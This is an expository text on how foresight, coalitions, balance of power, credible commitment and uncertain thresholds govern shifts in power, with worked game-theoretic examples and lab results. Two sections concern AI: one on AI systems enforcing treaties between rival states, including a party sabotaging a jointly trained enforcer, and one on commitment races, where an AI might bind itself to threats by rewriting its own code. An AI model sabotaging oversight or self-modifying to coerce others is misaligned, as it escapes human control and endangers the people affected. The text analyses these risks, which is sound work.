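With more states, the fear of a slippery slope can produce an odd pattern. Suppose there are five constitutions, numbered 1 to 5, each sharing power more widely than the one before. The group in charge under each constitution would most like to move to the next one, if there is one, but would rather stay put than move two steps further. It never wants to go back.

Myopic groups would move step by step from state 1 to state 5. With foresight, 5 is stable and 4 leads to 5. The group in charge at 3 would like to move to 4 but stays because it knows that 4 leads to 5. Since 3 is stable, the group at 2 moves there. The group at 1 stays because it sees that 2 leads to 3. The society therefore has three stable states, 1, 3 and 5, with tipping points between them that exist only because people look ahead. If a group gets 3 per period in the state one step ahead, 2 in its current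 state and 1 in the state two steps ahead, these states are stable when the discount factor δ is above 1/2.

If there is also a sixth constitution that the group at 5 would like to adopt, the stable states become 2, 4 and 6, and every earlier prediction about where the society would stop is wrong. A forecast based on this kind of reasoning depends on knowing what lies at the far end of the sequence, usually the part people know least about.

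Patience instead removed stable states in Acemoglu and Robinson's contest between state and society, and for the planner who controlled h alone, because a player who gave something up to make a change still took part in later decisions. In the monarchy, the elite hands the next decision to someone else. Foresight never removes a stable state in this framework, because a state that no winning coalition would leave even for an immediate gain is stable with or without foresight.

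### When the weak can safely remove the strong

*Coalition Formation in Non-Democracies* (Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin, 2006; journal version 2008) studies ruling groups whose members can remove one another. Members who together hold more than half of the group's strength can expel the rest, who get nothing and cannot return. The remaining members share the income in proportion to their strength, so each prefers few, weak partners.

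One of their examples has four players, A, B, C and D, with strengths of 3, 4, 5 and 10. The method starts with the smallest groups:

1. Anyone who rules alone is safe.
2. No pair is stable, because the stronger member can remove the weaker.
3. A, B and C together are stable. None of them has more than half of their total of 12. Any two could expel the third, but the weaker of those two would be the next to go, and so refuses.
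4. No group of three that includes D is stable. D is stronger than any two of the others combined and would expel both.
5. All four together are unstable. A, B and C hold 12 of the 22 units of strength and can trust one another once D has gone, so they expel D.

A, B and C are safe from one another because no coalition of two of them would last. If D's strength were 13, D would hold more than half of the total of 25 and rule alone.

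The strongest player's prospects therefore change abruptly. D gets nothing at any strength between 5 and 12, but everything just above 12. At 10, D would do better to give up more than half its strength, because at 4.5, A and B would ally with it and expel C instead. A ruler can also protect itself by keeping everyone else weak, since D would be safe at 10 if the other three had less than 10 between them. Egorov and Sonin (2026), in *The Political Economics of Non-democracy*, survey how dictators try to survive coups and the breakdown of their support coalitions. One common practice is to appoint loyalists to jobs that require competence.

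An attractor model might instead assume that the strongest player always grows. Let sᵢ be a player's share of total strength and Q the sum of all the squared shares. A simple rule of this kind is

dsᵢ/dt = sᵢ(sᵢ − Q)

Players with a share above Q grow and the rest shrink. Here Q starts at 0.31. D has a share of 0.45 and the others have at most 0.23, so D grows and eventually holds everything.

Myopic actors reach a different outcome, in which only B remains. A, B and C expel D because that immediately raises their incomes. A and B then expel C for the same reason, and finally B expels A.

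| How the players behave | Who ends up with power |
|---|---|
| No one chooses, and the strongest always grows | D (strength 10) |
| Everyone takes the best immediate gain | B (strength 4) |
| Everyone considers where a change would end | A, B and C together |

In this example, a shared arrangement survives only if the actors foresee what follows from breaking it, though they don't need much patience. A is the most tempted to cheat, because expelling C would raise A's share of the income from 1/4 to 3/7 for one period, before B takes everything. A refuses to expel C if its discount factor δ is above 5/12, or about 0.42.

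Growth could still undo the result. If D's share follows the rule above, it passes one half after about 0.6 units of time, and by then the other three are too weak to act. The trio also lasts only while no member outgrows the other two. If C were on course to pass 7, A and B would have a motive to act against C before it did, even though doing so would leave A at B's mercy.

When all players are nearly equal in strength, the only stable group sizes are 1, 3, 7, 15 and so on. In a group of four, five or six, a stable trio holds more than half of the strength and expels the others. In a group of seven, three members are too weak to expel the rest, and any four that did so would then be unstable themselves. Adding one ally to a stable coalition of three can therefore make it less secure.

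### What the predictions depend on

Acemoglu and colleagues assume that everyone loses a small amount of payoff whenever the state changes, which helps to rule out endless switching between states. A large loss can make one shift possible by blocking a later one. Suppose that moving from constitutional monarchy to democracy would require a revolution. At δ = 0.9, democracy is worth 20 more to the middle class than constitutional monarchy, so the middle class would not revolt if the revolution itself would lower its payoff by more than 20. Constitutional monarchy would then be stable, and the elite would introduce it willingly.

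Majority preferences must also not run in a circle. Suppose one majority prefers x to y, another prefers y to z, and a third prefers z to x. If x is stable, society leaves y for x, so y is unstable. The only state a majority prefers to z is y, which is unstable, so z is stable. But a majority prefers z to x, so x can't be stable. Assuming instead that y or z is stable leads to the same contradiction, so the method gives no answer.

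Contests over how to divide a fixed prize often produce cycles, because two of three parties can always gain by cutting the third one's share. Cycles are less likely when the states lie along a single line, such as the share of decisions that humans control. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that there are no cycles if each person has a favourite point on the line and likes other points less the further they are from it, and if the winning coalitions meet some minimal conditions.

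The parties must also be unable to make binding promises. If the middle class could make one, both sides would get the constitutional monarchy they want. Among the four players, however, a binding promise might harm A and B. D could offer C half of the income forever in return for expelling them. Together D and C hold 15 of the 22 units, and C would get 1/2 of the income instead of 5/12. But A and B might make C a better offer, and the bidding could then cycle.

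The model also makes it easy to join a coalition. A winning coalition acts if all its members prefer the result, and no member has to fight or worry that the others won't join in. Countries facing an expanding empire have to worry about having to fight and about whether the others will join them.

### How often did threatened states combine?

Scholars of international relations have long predicted that weaker states will combine against the strongest. In the best-known version of this *balance-of-power theory*, Kenneth Waltz claims that lasting domination is nearly impossible because other states copy a rising power's methods and form hostile coalitions (Oxford University Press article, 2019). According to the same article, almost all such theories began as explanations of modern Europe.

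*The Balance of Power in World History* (Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth, 2007) tests the theory with eight case studies from elsewhere, including ancient Assyria, India, China and Rome. It counts an alliance as *balancing* only if it aimed to check a state that might dominate the whole system, and counts joining the strongest power against a local enemy as *bandwagoning*. It reports that the outcome in these cases "over and over again is hegemony, not balance". A companion article, *Testing Balance of Power Theory in World History* (Wohlforth, Little and colleagues, 2007), concludes that the evidence contradicts any theory that predicts a general tendency towards balance.

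States did sometimes combine against Assyria. In 853 BC, the kings of Damascus, Hamath and Israel fought the Assyrians together at Qarqar and slowed their advance. About 120 years later, Israel and Damascus attacked Judah, whose king paid Assyria to help him. Assyria destroyed Damascus and then Israel, and Judah became an Assyrian tributary.

Eight cases are too few to give a reliable success rate, and the result depends partly on definitions. Kaufman and colleagues classify a system as a hierarchy if one state dominates most of it, so Rome counts even though Parthia stayed independent. But the cases are strong evidence against Waltz's claim that domination has led back to balance throughout history. Nexon (2009) reviewed four books on the subject in *The Balance of Power in the Balance* and also concluded that balance is not the normal condition of international politics. Nexon adds in *W(h)ither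 balance-of-power theory?*, a Duck of Minerva blog post about the review, that a weaker version of the theory might survive if it kept the claim that states respond to threats as Waltz described but no longer predicted that a balance results.

Defenders of the theory have mostly narrowed it. Levy and Thompson (2010), in *Balancing on Land and at Sea*, examined five centuries of alliances and found that European states often combined against a dominant land power. They rarely combined against the leading sea power, and when it grew stronger they were more likely to join it. Levy and Thompson argue that this is because sea powers mainly want markets, while land powers want their neighbours' territory. In the coalition model's terms, states consider where a shift in power would end and resist only if they dislike that outcome. This amendment is reasonable, but it makes the theory much less general.

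Even the European record is open to dispute. Sofka argues that the eighteenth-century great powers sought primacy and that any balance was at most an unintended effect. Kaufman and colleagues mention that Europe's balance may have lasted because new powers such as Russia and the United States kept entering from outside. Neither explanation requires anyone to have foreseen and prevented hegemony.

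The closest historical match to A, B and C is a system of three great powers. Motin (2024) studied three such systems and found that the two weaker powers usually allied against the strongest. When one power suddenly declined, the others had a strong incentive to race each other for what it had. Similarly, in the coalition model, if A's strength falls from 3 to below 1, A and B together are weaker than C, and the trio is no longer stable. Both of Motin's Chinese cases, the Three Kingdoms and the late Northern and Southern Dynasties, ended with a single ruler, in 280 and 589. An alliance of the weaker powers can evidently delay domination for decades without preventing it.

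Walt (2026) argues in *The Balance-of-Power Theory Strikes Again* that other countries' reactions to Donald Trump's threats should surprise nobody. Those reactions may fit the theory, but it is too early to tell whether they will restore a balance.

### Why threatened states leave the work to others

Threatened states, like the four groups that needed three members to lift h past the tipping point, would each rather *free-ride*, or let the others bear the burden. Suppose that it takes three of four states to stop a rising power, that the burden of joining equals a quarter of what each state would gain from success, and that each joins with probability q. A state's own choice is decisive when exactly two of the other three join, which has probability 3q²(1 − q).

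Joining is worthwhile if this chance is above 1/4, which is true when q is between about 0.36 and 0.90. The states' expectations of one another have their own tipping point, at about 0.36. If each state thinks the others are less likely than that to join, resistance collapses, even though each would gain four times as much from success as it would lose by joining. If they think it more likely, q settles near 0.90 and the coalition succeeds 94 per cent of the time.

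Larger coalitions are harder to form. If 30 of 40 states had to join, one state's choice would be decisive at most 15 per cent of the time, whatever the value of q. If the cost of joining stayed the same, no state would join unless the states could agree on exactly which 30 would act.

Robert Jervis's *System Effects* (1997) is about how actions in a connected system produce unintended results, and what happens when people anticipate them. Both the rising power and the bystanders can anticipate balancing. A ruler who expects a hostile coalition may stop expanding before one forms, which keeps the balance without visible resistance. A distant state that expects the ruler's neighbours to resist may stay out, and if enough states do so, the coalition is too weak to stop the ruler. Belief in balance-of-power theory can therefore make its prediction come true or fail, depending on who holds the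 belief.

Kaufman and colleagues describe several other obstacles. A state on the frontier may submit because resistance would mean destruction. States may disagree about which power is the real threat, particularly if several want to dominate. Powerful people at home may block attempts to copy a rival's successful reforms if those reforms would hurt them.

States do sometimes unite against one threat and open the way for another. In 201 BC, Rhodes and Pergamum asked Rome for help against Macedon. Rome defeated Macedon within four years, and by 146 BC it controlled Greece. But Pergamum gained a great deal of territory from the alliance and kept its own kings until 133 BC, so a ruler who discounted the future heavily enough might have made the same choice even with full knowledge of the result.

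A rising power can also break up a coalition by buying off its members one at a time. The state of Qin did this repeatedly before it unified China. According to the historian Sima Qian, in 313 BC a Qin minister offered the king of Chu 600 *li* of land to end his alliance with Qi. The king agreed, but when he sent for the land, the minister said he had offered six *li*. Qin conquered Chu in 223 BC and Qi, its last rival, two years later.

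## Test whether promises about future power can be believed

Once the king of Chu had given up his alliance, nobody could make Qin keep its promise. Many bargains over power have the same commitment problem, because one side gives something up now in return for what the other promises to do later. A commitment deliberately attaches a penalty to breaking the promise, and it can preserve an arrangement that would otherwise collapse.

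### How giving up options can help

*Commitment in Sequential Bargaining* (Chlass and Miettinen, 2025) credits Thomas Schelling with first explaining, in 1956, how a party to a bargain can gain by reducing its own freedom of choice. In the monarchy example, the elite would grant a constitution if the middle class faced a penalty of more than 20 for moving on to democracy. The middle class could create that penalty itself by depositing something worth more than 20 with a reliable third party and agreeing to forfeit it if it ever introduced democracy. This would triple the middle class's payoff, even though it would make its favourite option less attractive.

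English kings had a similar problem before the Glorious Revolution of 1688. *The Political Coase Theorem* (Galiani, Torrens and Yanguas, 2014) summarises Douglass North and Barry Weingast's account. Lenders did not trust the king to repay, and Parliament would not vote new taxes because he had so much discretion over spending, so he sold monopoly licences, a very inefficient way to raise money. After the revolution, the king could no longer dissolve Parliament or dismiss judges at will, and Parliament gained much more control over spending. Parliament had also helped remove two kings, which gave later ones a reason to respect the new limits.

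### Extending the vote as a commitment

In the nineteenth century, several European elites gave the vote to people who were likely to tax them. Acemoglu and Robinson (2000) argue in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* that the elites did so to prevent revolution. An elite could calm unrest by redistributing income, but it would have no reason to continue once the unrest ended, so a promise to continue was hard to believe. The vote let the poor set taxes even when there was no unrest. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2024), which awarded Acemoglu, Robinson and Simon Johnson the economics Nobel, says the same kind of commitment problem helps explain why inefficient institutions persist.

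A simplified version of the model makes it easiest to see when a promise fails without a transfer of power. The elite and the poor dispute one unit of income per period. In each period, the poor are organised enough to revolt with probability q. When they are, the elite hands over at most the whole unit; otherwise it gives nothing. Let R be the average income per period the poor could expect from a revolution.

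1. If the poor accept redistribution now, they receive 1 this period. In a discounted average over all periods, the present one has a weight of 1 − δ.
2. All later periods together have a weight of δ, but the poor receive 1 in only a fraction q of them.
3. Accepting is therefore worth (1 − δ) + δq, or 1 − δ(1 − q).
4. The promise fails, and the poor revolt unless they gain lasting power, if

1 − δ(1 − q) < R

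With δ = 0.9 and R = 0.54, the promise fails whenever q is below 0.49. At q = 0.2, for example, accepting is worth 0.28. Less patient people are easier to buy off. At δ = 0.5, the same promise is worth 0.6, and the poor accept it. The elite have to offer more than money because the poor look ahead.

The condition also implies that a frequent threat of revolution makes reform less likely, because the elite will have to keep paying anyway. Acemoglu and Robinson use this to explain why Germany, which had the largest socialist party in Europe, introduced a welfare state under Bismarck but did not become a full democracy until 1919. Britain, whose workers were less well organised, extended the vote in 1832, 1867 and 1884.

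Acemoglu and Robinson originally found that the elite always extends the vote when the condition holds. *Why did the West Extend the Franchise? A Correction* (2018) revised that result because the poor can also look ahead to the next threat. If they expect to get the vote then, accepting money now is worth 0.74 to them in the example with q = 0.2, so they will not revolt today. The elite can therefore delay reform. But if the poor expected it to delay every time, they would revolt. Between q = 0.09 and q = 0.49, neither reform nor delay is certain, and there is some risk of revolution.

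This gap closes if the elite can share power by degrees, the case that *Democratization as a Continuous Choice* (2020) examines. The elite then offers a permanent share just large enough to prevent a revolt, about 36 per cent of the disputed income in the paper's example. The poor gain nothing by waiting, because the next offer would be no better.

The British record partly fits the argument about credibility. The Hyde Park riots of July 1866 came shortly before the 1867 Reform Act, which raised the electorate from 1.4 to 2.5 million. Taxes grew from 8 per cent of national product in 1867 to 19 per cent in 1927, long after the riots were over, as we would expect if the transfer of power lasted. The role of the threat of revolution is less certain. Acemoglu and Robinson quote the prime minister Earl Grey on the need to prevent a revolution in 1832, but Osborne (2024), in *Comment on a passage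 in "Why did the West extend the franchise?"*, argues that they misinterpret him and finds errors in their evidence. Lizzeri and Persico, in *Why did the elites extend the suffrage*, accept that latent violence helped, but question whether the danger was serious enough to persuade the elite by itself. The argument about credibility could be right even if the elite had other reasons to act.

### When shared power makes a partner dangerous

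A seat in government gives its holder income and can also provide the means to overthrow that government. In 1979 a peace deal in Chad divided the presidency, vice presidency and defence ministry among three warring parties. The defence minister used his troops to attack the government and won in 1982. Paine (2024), in *The Threat-Enhancing Effect of Authoritarian Power Sharing*, adds this danger to the theory.

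Suppose R is 0.54 because a revolt has a 60 per cent chance of success and fighting permanently destroys a tenth of all income. If sharing power raises the chance of success to 80 per cent, a revolt becomes worth 0.72 to the opposition. With q = 0.2, the ruler must now give up 61 per cent of income permanently instead of 36 per cent, and the rest whenever a threat arises. That leaves the ruler with 0.28 on average, less than the 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36 from refusing to share power and fighting the revolt, so the ruler fights. Both sides could do better if the opposition could promise not to exploit its new strength, but now it is the opposition that can't make a credible promise. If sharing power raised the chance of success only to 70 per cent, the ruler would keep 0.37 and accept.

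Paine finds that extra strength can also help protect a deal, because it lets the opposition resist a ruler who later tries to cancel it. Acemoglu and Robinson's model assumes that nobody can withdraw the vote once the elite has granted it. But France introduced universal male suffrage after the revolution of 1848, then took the vote from 2.8 million men with new restrictions in 1850. Louis Napoleon seized power the following year.

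Luo (2023), in *Self-Enforcing Power Dynamics*, models how an institution can restrain a ruler even if nobody outside can enforce it. The ruler occasionally gets a chance to grab more power, up to a physical limit set by things like geography and military technology. The opposition occasionally gets a chance to fight, but less often as the ruler grows stronger. If the physical limit is neither very high nor very low, the two can settle on a lower limit that the ruler chooses not to cross because crossing it would start a war. Only foresight can create this resting point. Several such limits may be possible. Unless the physical limit is fairly low, a war caused entirely by mutual suspicion is also possible. An opposition that expects a power grab fights early, and a ruler who expects a fight has no reason to hold back.

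### Commitment in the laboratory

Galiani and colleagues tested whether people share power when promises are binding. They recruited 160 students at a university in Argentina and paired each "ruler" with a "citizen", though the instructions called them only players 1 and 2. The citizen chose an effort e between 0 and 1, which produced an income of 0.5 + 2e but reduced the value of leisure. The ruler could tax all of this income or give up the power to tax in return for a payment. Each student played two practice rounds and four paid rounds, earning about five US dollars per point.

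Without binding promises, a selfish ruler takes everything, so a selfish citizen does no work. If the ruler's promised tax has some probability of being binding, the citizen's optimal effort is twice that probability, up to a maximum of 1. A 25 per cent chance should produce half effort, and a chance of 50 per cent or more should produce full effort. If only the citizen can make a binding promise, the ruler has to give up power before benefiting from that promise.

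| Whose promises are binding | Predicted joint payoff | Actual joint payoff | Rulers who gave up power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's | 1.00 | 1.51 | 10% |
| The ruler's, with a 25% chance | 1.88 | 1.53 | 4% |
| The ruler's, with a 75% chance | 2.50 | 1.96 | 2.5% |
| The citizen's, always | 2.50 | 2.01 | 51% |

Strong commitments raised the joint payoff by about 30 per cent, but weak ones made almost no difference. Students cooperated more than the theory predicts when no promise was binding, and less when commitment was strong. A partial guarantee may therefore achieve much less in practice than in theory.

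The last row is the closest to a transfer of political power. Rulers should have accepted any payment above 0.5 points, yet half of them kept their power. Those who gave it up received an average of 1.19 points. The others had been offered an average of only 0.74 and earned 1.02 by refusing, because citizens worked somewhat even without protection, so turning down a low offer was usually sensible. Pairs in which the ruler stepped down earned 2.48 points together, out of a possible 2.5.

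Commitment can also help a player win a larger share. In the *ultimatum game*, a proposer suggests how to divide a sum, and if the responder rejects the division, neither gets anything. In theory the proposer takes almost everything, because the responder is better off with a tiny amount than with nothing. But if the responder can commit beforehand to rejecting low offers, theory predicts that she takes almost everything instead. When Chlass and Miettinen gave some responders this power, they used it but demanded less than the theory predicts, and less than proposers claimed for themselves in the ordinary ultimatum game. When both players could commit at the same time, some proposers did so even though they could not benefit.

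By the late rounds, players in both commitment versions lost almost nothing to rejected offers, while players of the ordinary game still lost a significant amount. Chlass and Miettinen find that the results are consistent with players caring about reciprocity and equal opportunity. This restraint is encouraging, but the players were dividing modest sums under rules that the experimenters enforced.

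### Could AI systems enforce agreements between rivals?

Rival states have no experimenter to enforce their deals. Citizens can rely on contracts because the state is stronger than either party. States have sometimes created an enforcer above themselves, as the American states did when they gave military power to a federal government. No world institution has ever had enough power or trust to enforce deals between the great powers.

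Some writers on AI think rivals could make promises about future power believable by handing control of their weapons to AI systems built to follow agreed rules indefinitely. A rising state could then bind its future conduct, which would remove its declining rival's motive for preventive war. States could also cut the arms spending they maintain only because others spend. If such agreements became common, deliberate design would matter more and competitive selection less, so forecasts that extend today's drift of power into the distant future would be less reliable.

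The idea could fail in at least three ways. First, states might forbid their AI systems to negotiate, although a leader could get around a narrow ban by using other systems or bargaining directly. Second, the parties might not know enough about how an AI enforcer will behave, since they can't learn this by inspecting its parameters, and one party could sabotage an enforcer they train together. Joint custody and mutual inspection would help, and the parties may need only enough verification to make the deal better than fighting. Third, leaders might not trust the systems. Supporters reply that leaders will already depend on AI to run their armies and economies, but depending on one's own system is different from trusting one that can overrule it.

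A more serious objection is that conflict may come before an enforcer does. AI could speed up shifts in power, which makes commitment problems worse, and a state that expects to lose everything may not wait. Suppose a state would keep half of a disputed prize under an enforced agreement, and would get 0.4 of it on average by fighting now. Each year, an enforcer becomes available with probability *a*, and the rival gains a decisive lead and takes everything with probability *b*. Ignoring discounting, waiting is worth 0.5 × *a*/(*a* + *b*), which exceeds 0.4 only if *a* is more than four times *b*. If the yearly risk of a decisive lead is 5 per cent, the yearly chance of an enforcer has to be above 20 per cent for waiting to be better. Higher stakes give rivals more reason to negotiate, but do not make trustworthy enforcement arrive sooner.

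Even a successful agreement could be bad, because it would reflect the balance of power when it was made and might preserve that balance permanently, including the power of leaders who made the deal for their own benefit.

### Commitment races

Better technology for making binding promises also makes it easier to bind oneself to a threat. *The "Commitment Races" problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) describes a *commitment race*, in which each party hurries to bind itself before the other does. Kokotajlo is concerned with agents that choose only by expected consequences. They will give in to a credible threat, because once the threat has been made, giving in is the better option, and they will threaten others who reason the same way.

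The game of chicken is the standard example. Two parties are on course for a collision, and each can give way or hold firm. In this version, the first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's:

| | B gives way | B holds firm |
|---|---|---|
| A gives way | 3, 3 | 1, 5 |
| A holds firm | 5, 1 | −10, −10 |

If A visibly binds itself to hold firm, B's best reply is to give way, so A gets 5. But B can bind itself too, so the choice between binding at once and waiting has the same payoffs as the original game. If both wait, they can compromise and get 3 each. If only one binds, it gets 5 and the other gets 1. If both bind before seeing what the other has done, they collide.

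A party does better by binding at once than by waiting if the chance that its rival is also binding is below 2/13, or about 15 per cent. If each party puts that chance at 10 per cent, each expects 3.5 from binding and 2.8 from waiting, so both bind and each loses 10. Being able to make commitments has moved the danger earlier, to a time when the parties know less.

Kokotajlo stresses that clock time is not what matters, because a party that can predict its rival's commitment has to respond to it even before the rival makes it. So the better forecaster may be the one who gives way. Agents that expect this have a reason to commit before they think too much about their rivals, and so before they have thought carefully about what they are promising.

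Parties can also fail to reach a deal when each demands only what a respectable rule of fairness would give it. Suppose A and B divide a prize, B's benefit is proportional to its share, and A's benefit is the square root of its share. The Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the two benefits, gives B two thirds. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each party the same fraction of the most it could have gained, gives A 38 per cent. If B binds itself to accept no less than its Nash share and A to accept no less than its Kalai–Smorodinsky share, their demands add up to 105 per cent of the prize and no deal is possible.

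Kokotajlo did not claim to know that this would be a major problem for advanced AI. Threats and damaging fights are fairly rare among people today, partly because people have reputations to protect. Kokotajlo worried that an AI system might bind itself simply by changing its own code and care less about its reputation.

### Remedies for commitment races

One remedy is a *conditional commitment* to give way to anyone bound by the same rule and hold firm against everyone else. Two parties with this rule get 3 each, and a bully who knows about it in advance has no reason to hold firm. But each party must be able to verify the other's rule, and two parties whose rules define "the same" differently may still hold firm against each other. If the bully has already committed to holding firm, following the rule means losing 10, whereas giving way would have yielded 1.

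Another proposal is a compulsory delay. Each commitment would remain provisional for a fixed period, after which its maker could confirm or withdraw it in light of what others had announced. In the divided-prize example, A and B would have time to notice that their commitments clash. But someone has to enforce the delay, a party could still bind itself secretly, and the parties may race to confirm first instead.

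A third method is to refuse unfair demands just often enough to make them unprofitable. If $5 out of $10 is fair and someone demands $6, the other party accepts with a probability slightly below 5/6. The demand then brings in slightly less than $5 on average, and most encounters still end in a deal. In the divided prize, A regards 62 per cent as B's fair share, so it would accept B's demand for 67 per cent about 93 times in 100. The small disagreement creates a 7 per cent risk of failure rather than certain failure. The method does not help a party whose rival has miscalculated, or one that cannot survive a single failure.

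No general solution exists yet. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) suggested that a superintelligent system could avoid manipulation by not simulating its rival until it had committed itself. The author soon reported a potentially fatal flaw and now defends the proposal only as a way to keep a small overlap between commitments from escalating into disaster.

### Four questions to ask about a commitment

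1. **Who enforces it?** The enforcer may be a court, an ally, an AI system or the other party itself. It must also want to enforce the commitment when the time comes. A third party holding the middle class's deposit is useless if the middle class can bribe it to give the deposit back.

2. **Will the enforcer stay stronger than the party it is supposed to restrain?** Compare their strength at the date when breaking the promise would be most tempting. French voters had enough power to win the suffrage in 1848, but two years later could not defend it. In a model with a law of motion, this means following the enforcer's strength forward along with everyone else's.

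3. **Can others see a breach in time?** Suppose a breach brings 1 extra per period until someone discovers it, and a penalty of 2 per period forever afterwards. At δ = 0.9, the breach is worthwhile only if it stays hidden for at least 11 periods. At δ = 0.5, two periods are enough. Slow inspections may therefore restrain a patient party but not an impatient one, and no later penalty will matter if the breach itself destroys the enforcer.

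4. **Did the party bind itself before power shifted?** A party that has already become dominant has little reason to accept new limits. The rising players in the preventive-war experiment reduced attacks by binding themselves while their rivals were still strong. Commitment races set a limit on how early to act, because a party that binds itself before it understands its rivals may commit itself to a fight that nobody wants.

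## Estimate how much the actors foresee, and whether they can act on it

A party can bind itself in time only if it sees the shift in power coming. The earlier checks took that for granted. Krugman's workers forecast h exactly, and Acemoglu and colleagues' ruling groups work out where every expulsion would lead. Real governments, companies and voters see less, and some who see clearly can do nothing about it. Before assuming foresight, a modeller should check whether the actors:

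1. see the trend,
2. know roughly where the tipping point lies,
3. expect enough others to act, and
4. will still have the means to act when they decide to.

If any of these four conditions is not met, the fixed rule may still predict the outcome correctly. Even if each independently had an 80 per cent chance of being met, all four would be met only 41 per cent of the time. The conditions can also conflict, because actors who wait for a clearer view of the tipping point may lose the means to act.

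### A known threshold and an uncertain one

Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, tested what people do when they know a catastrophic threshold exists but not where it is. They divided 400 students in Magdeburg into groups of ten. Each student could buy up to 20 chips for a common pool, the first ten at €0.10 each and the next ten at €1 each. Each chip in the pool paid every group member €0.05. If the pool fell short of a threshold, every member lost a much larger sum.

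Before buying, the students proposed a group target and pledged personal contributions. Everyone saw these figures, but they were not binding. The researchers varied what the students knew about the threshold and the loss. At the end, a computerised spinning wheel determined anything still uncertain.

| Threshold (chips) | Loss per student | Average total pledged | Average total bought | Groups that avoided the loss |
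|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | €15 | 147 | 151 | 8 of 10 |
| 150 | €10 to €20 | 144 | 156 | 10 of 10 |
| 100 to 200 | €15 | 158 | 77 | 0 of 10 |
| 100 to 200 | €10 to €20 | 155 | 80 | 0 of 10 |

Uncertainty about the size of the loss didn't reduce cooperation, but uncertainty about the threshold caused it to collapse. Students who didn't know the threshold pledged slightly more than the others but then bought about half as much.

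The prices explain why. Suppose the threshold is 150 and nine students buy 15 chips each. The tenth student can then prevent a loss of €15 by spending €6 on the last 15 chips. If the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200, one more chip within that range lowers the risk by only one percentage point. The buyer gains €0.20 from it (€0.15 from the lower risk and the €0.05 payment), so nobody has a selfish reason to spend €1 on it. But the chip is worth €2 to the whole group, and all ten students would do best if everyone bought all 20.

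Too much uncertainty about the threshold makes an expensive chip not worth buying. The chip costs its buyer €0.95 after the payment. If the range of possible thresholds is w chips wide, the chip lowers the buyer's expected loss by €15/w. So if the others do their share, buying is worthwhile when w is below 15/0.95, or about 15.8. Barrett and Dannenberg (2014) tested ranges above and below this value in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*.

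| Threshold (chips) | Expected loss that one more chip prevents | Groups certain to avoid the loss | Students who bought at least what they pledged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | the full €15, if decisive | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | €1.50 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | €0.75 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | €0.50 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | €0.15 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

The other six groups in the 145-to-155 game each had at least a 30 per cent chance of escape. When the range was only ten chips wider, every group failed. This change is much sharper than in the preventive-war experiments, where attack rates rose gradually with the incentive to attack. But each version had only ten groups, and the first and last rows match the 2012 results so exactly that they are probably the same games.

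The same reasoning applies to the four groups that could each raise h by 0.004 from 0.49. Suppose the burden of pushing equals a quarter of what a group would gain from success, so that a push is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of success by more than 25 percentage points. If the tipping point could be anywhere from 0.494 to 0.506, a group that expects the other three to push will push too, because its own push raises the chance of success from two-thirds to certainty. If the range is 0.49 to 0.51, each push adds only 20 percentage points, so no group will push, although all four together would have an 80 per cent chance of success. Since nobody has even measured h, real actors are probably too uncertain about the tipping point for pushing to be worthwhile.

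### Warnings that arrive late

Uncertainty may shrink as a threshold approaches. Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025), in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, tested whether that restores cooperation. Players in groups of six each had $40 and could pay up to $4 into a common fund in each of ten rounds. If the fund ended below the threshold, they lost 90 per cent of what they had left. Some groups knew that the threshold was $120, while the rest knew only that it lay between $0 and $240. Halfway through, some of the groups that knew only the range received an unexpected warning that narrowed it.

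| Information about the threshold | Average chance of avoiding the loss |
|---|---|
| $120 from the start | 90% |
| $0 to $240 throughout | 42% |
| Warning narrows it to $84–$156 | 38% |
| Warning narrows it to $108–$132 | 61% |

The vague warning had no effect, while the precise one clearly raised contributions in the second half. The improvement from 42 to 61 per cent could be due to chance, because each version had only ten groups. Only two of the groups with the precise warning paid in the $132 that would have made them safe. Groups paid in about $124 on average, so about $1.30 more per player would have been enough.

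These groups did better under uncertainty than Barrett and Dannenberg's, possibly because they could watch one another's payments and adjust. But they began with all their money and could spend at most a tenth of it per round. People who receive a warning about power may already have lost much of what they would need to respond.

### How many steps ahead people reason

To predict whether others will act, people have to forecast what those others expect, and they do not carry such forecasts very far. In *Unraveling in Guessing Games* (1995), the economist Rosemarie Nagel asked groups of students to pick a number from 0 to 100. The student closest to two thirds of the average won. Someone who expects random picks should guess 33, which is two thirds of 50. Someone who expects everyone else to reason that way should guess 22, and a further step gives 15. If everyone reasons without limit, they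 all pick 0.

The first guesses averaged about 37. A student who reasoned all the way to 0 would have done badly, because the winning number was around 24. Guesses fell when the same group played again, partly because players could see the previous result. Camerer, Ho and Chong found in 2004 that an average of about one and a half steps of reasoning fits people's first choices in many games.

The number of steps matters in the example of the five constitutions, in which each group in charge would like to move one constitution further but no more. Suppose one step means assuming that nobody will move again. Two steps means assuming that all the others reason one step, and so on. A patient society that starts at constitution 1 then ends up in different places:

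| Steps of reasoning | Final constitution |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5 |
| 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 |
| 4 or more | 1 |

With three steps of foresight, the group at 1 wrongly expects the group at 2 to stay there, so it moves to 2. The group at 2 then moves to 3, where the society stops, and the first group likes 3 less than 1. A little more foresight can therefore leave a group worse off. Governments have analysts and time, so they may reason further than students in a laboratory. But a forecaster who predicts that a society will stay at constitution 1 because everyone foresees the slippery slope should check that the result does not depend on an exact number of steps.

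### Would people notice a slow loss of power?

Forecasters may predict too many disasters because extending a trend is easier than working out how people will respond to it, a tendency called sleepwalk bias. Marx expected the ruling classes to let a revolution happen, but several European elites extended the vote instead. Malthus warned that population would outgrow the food supply, but farmers learned to grow much more food. Before 2000, programmers corrected dates in software that would otherwise have failed.

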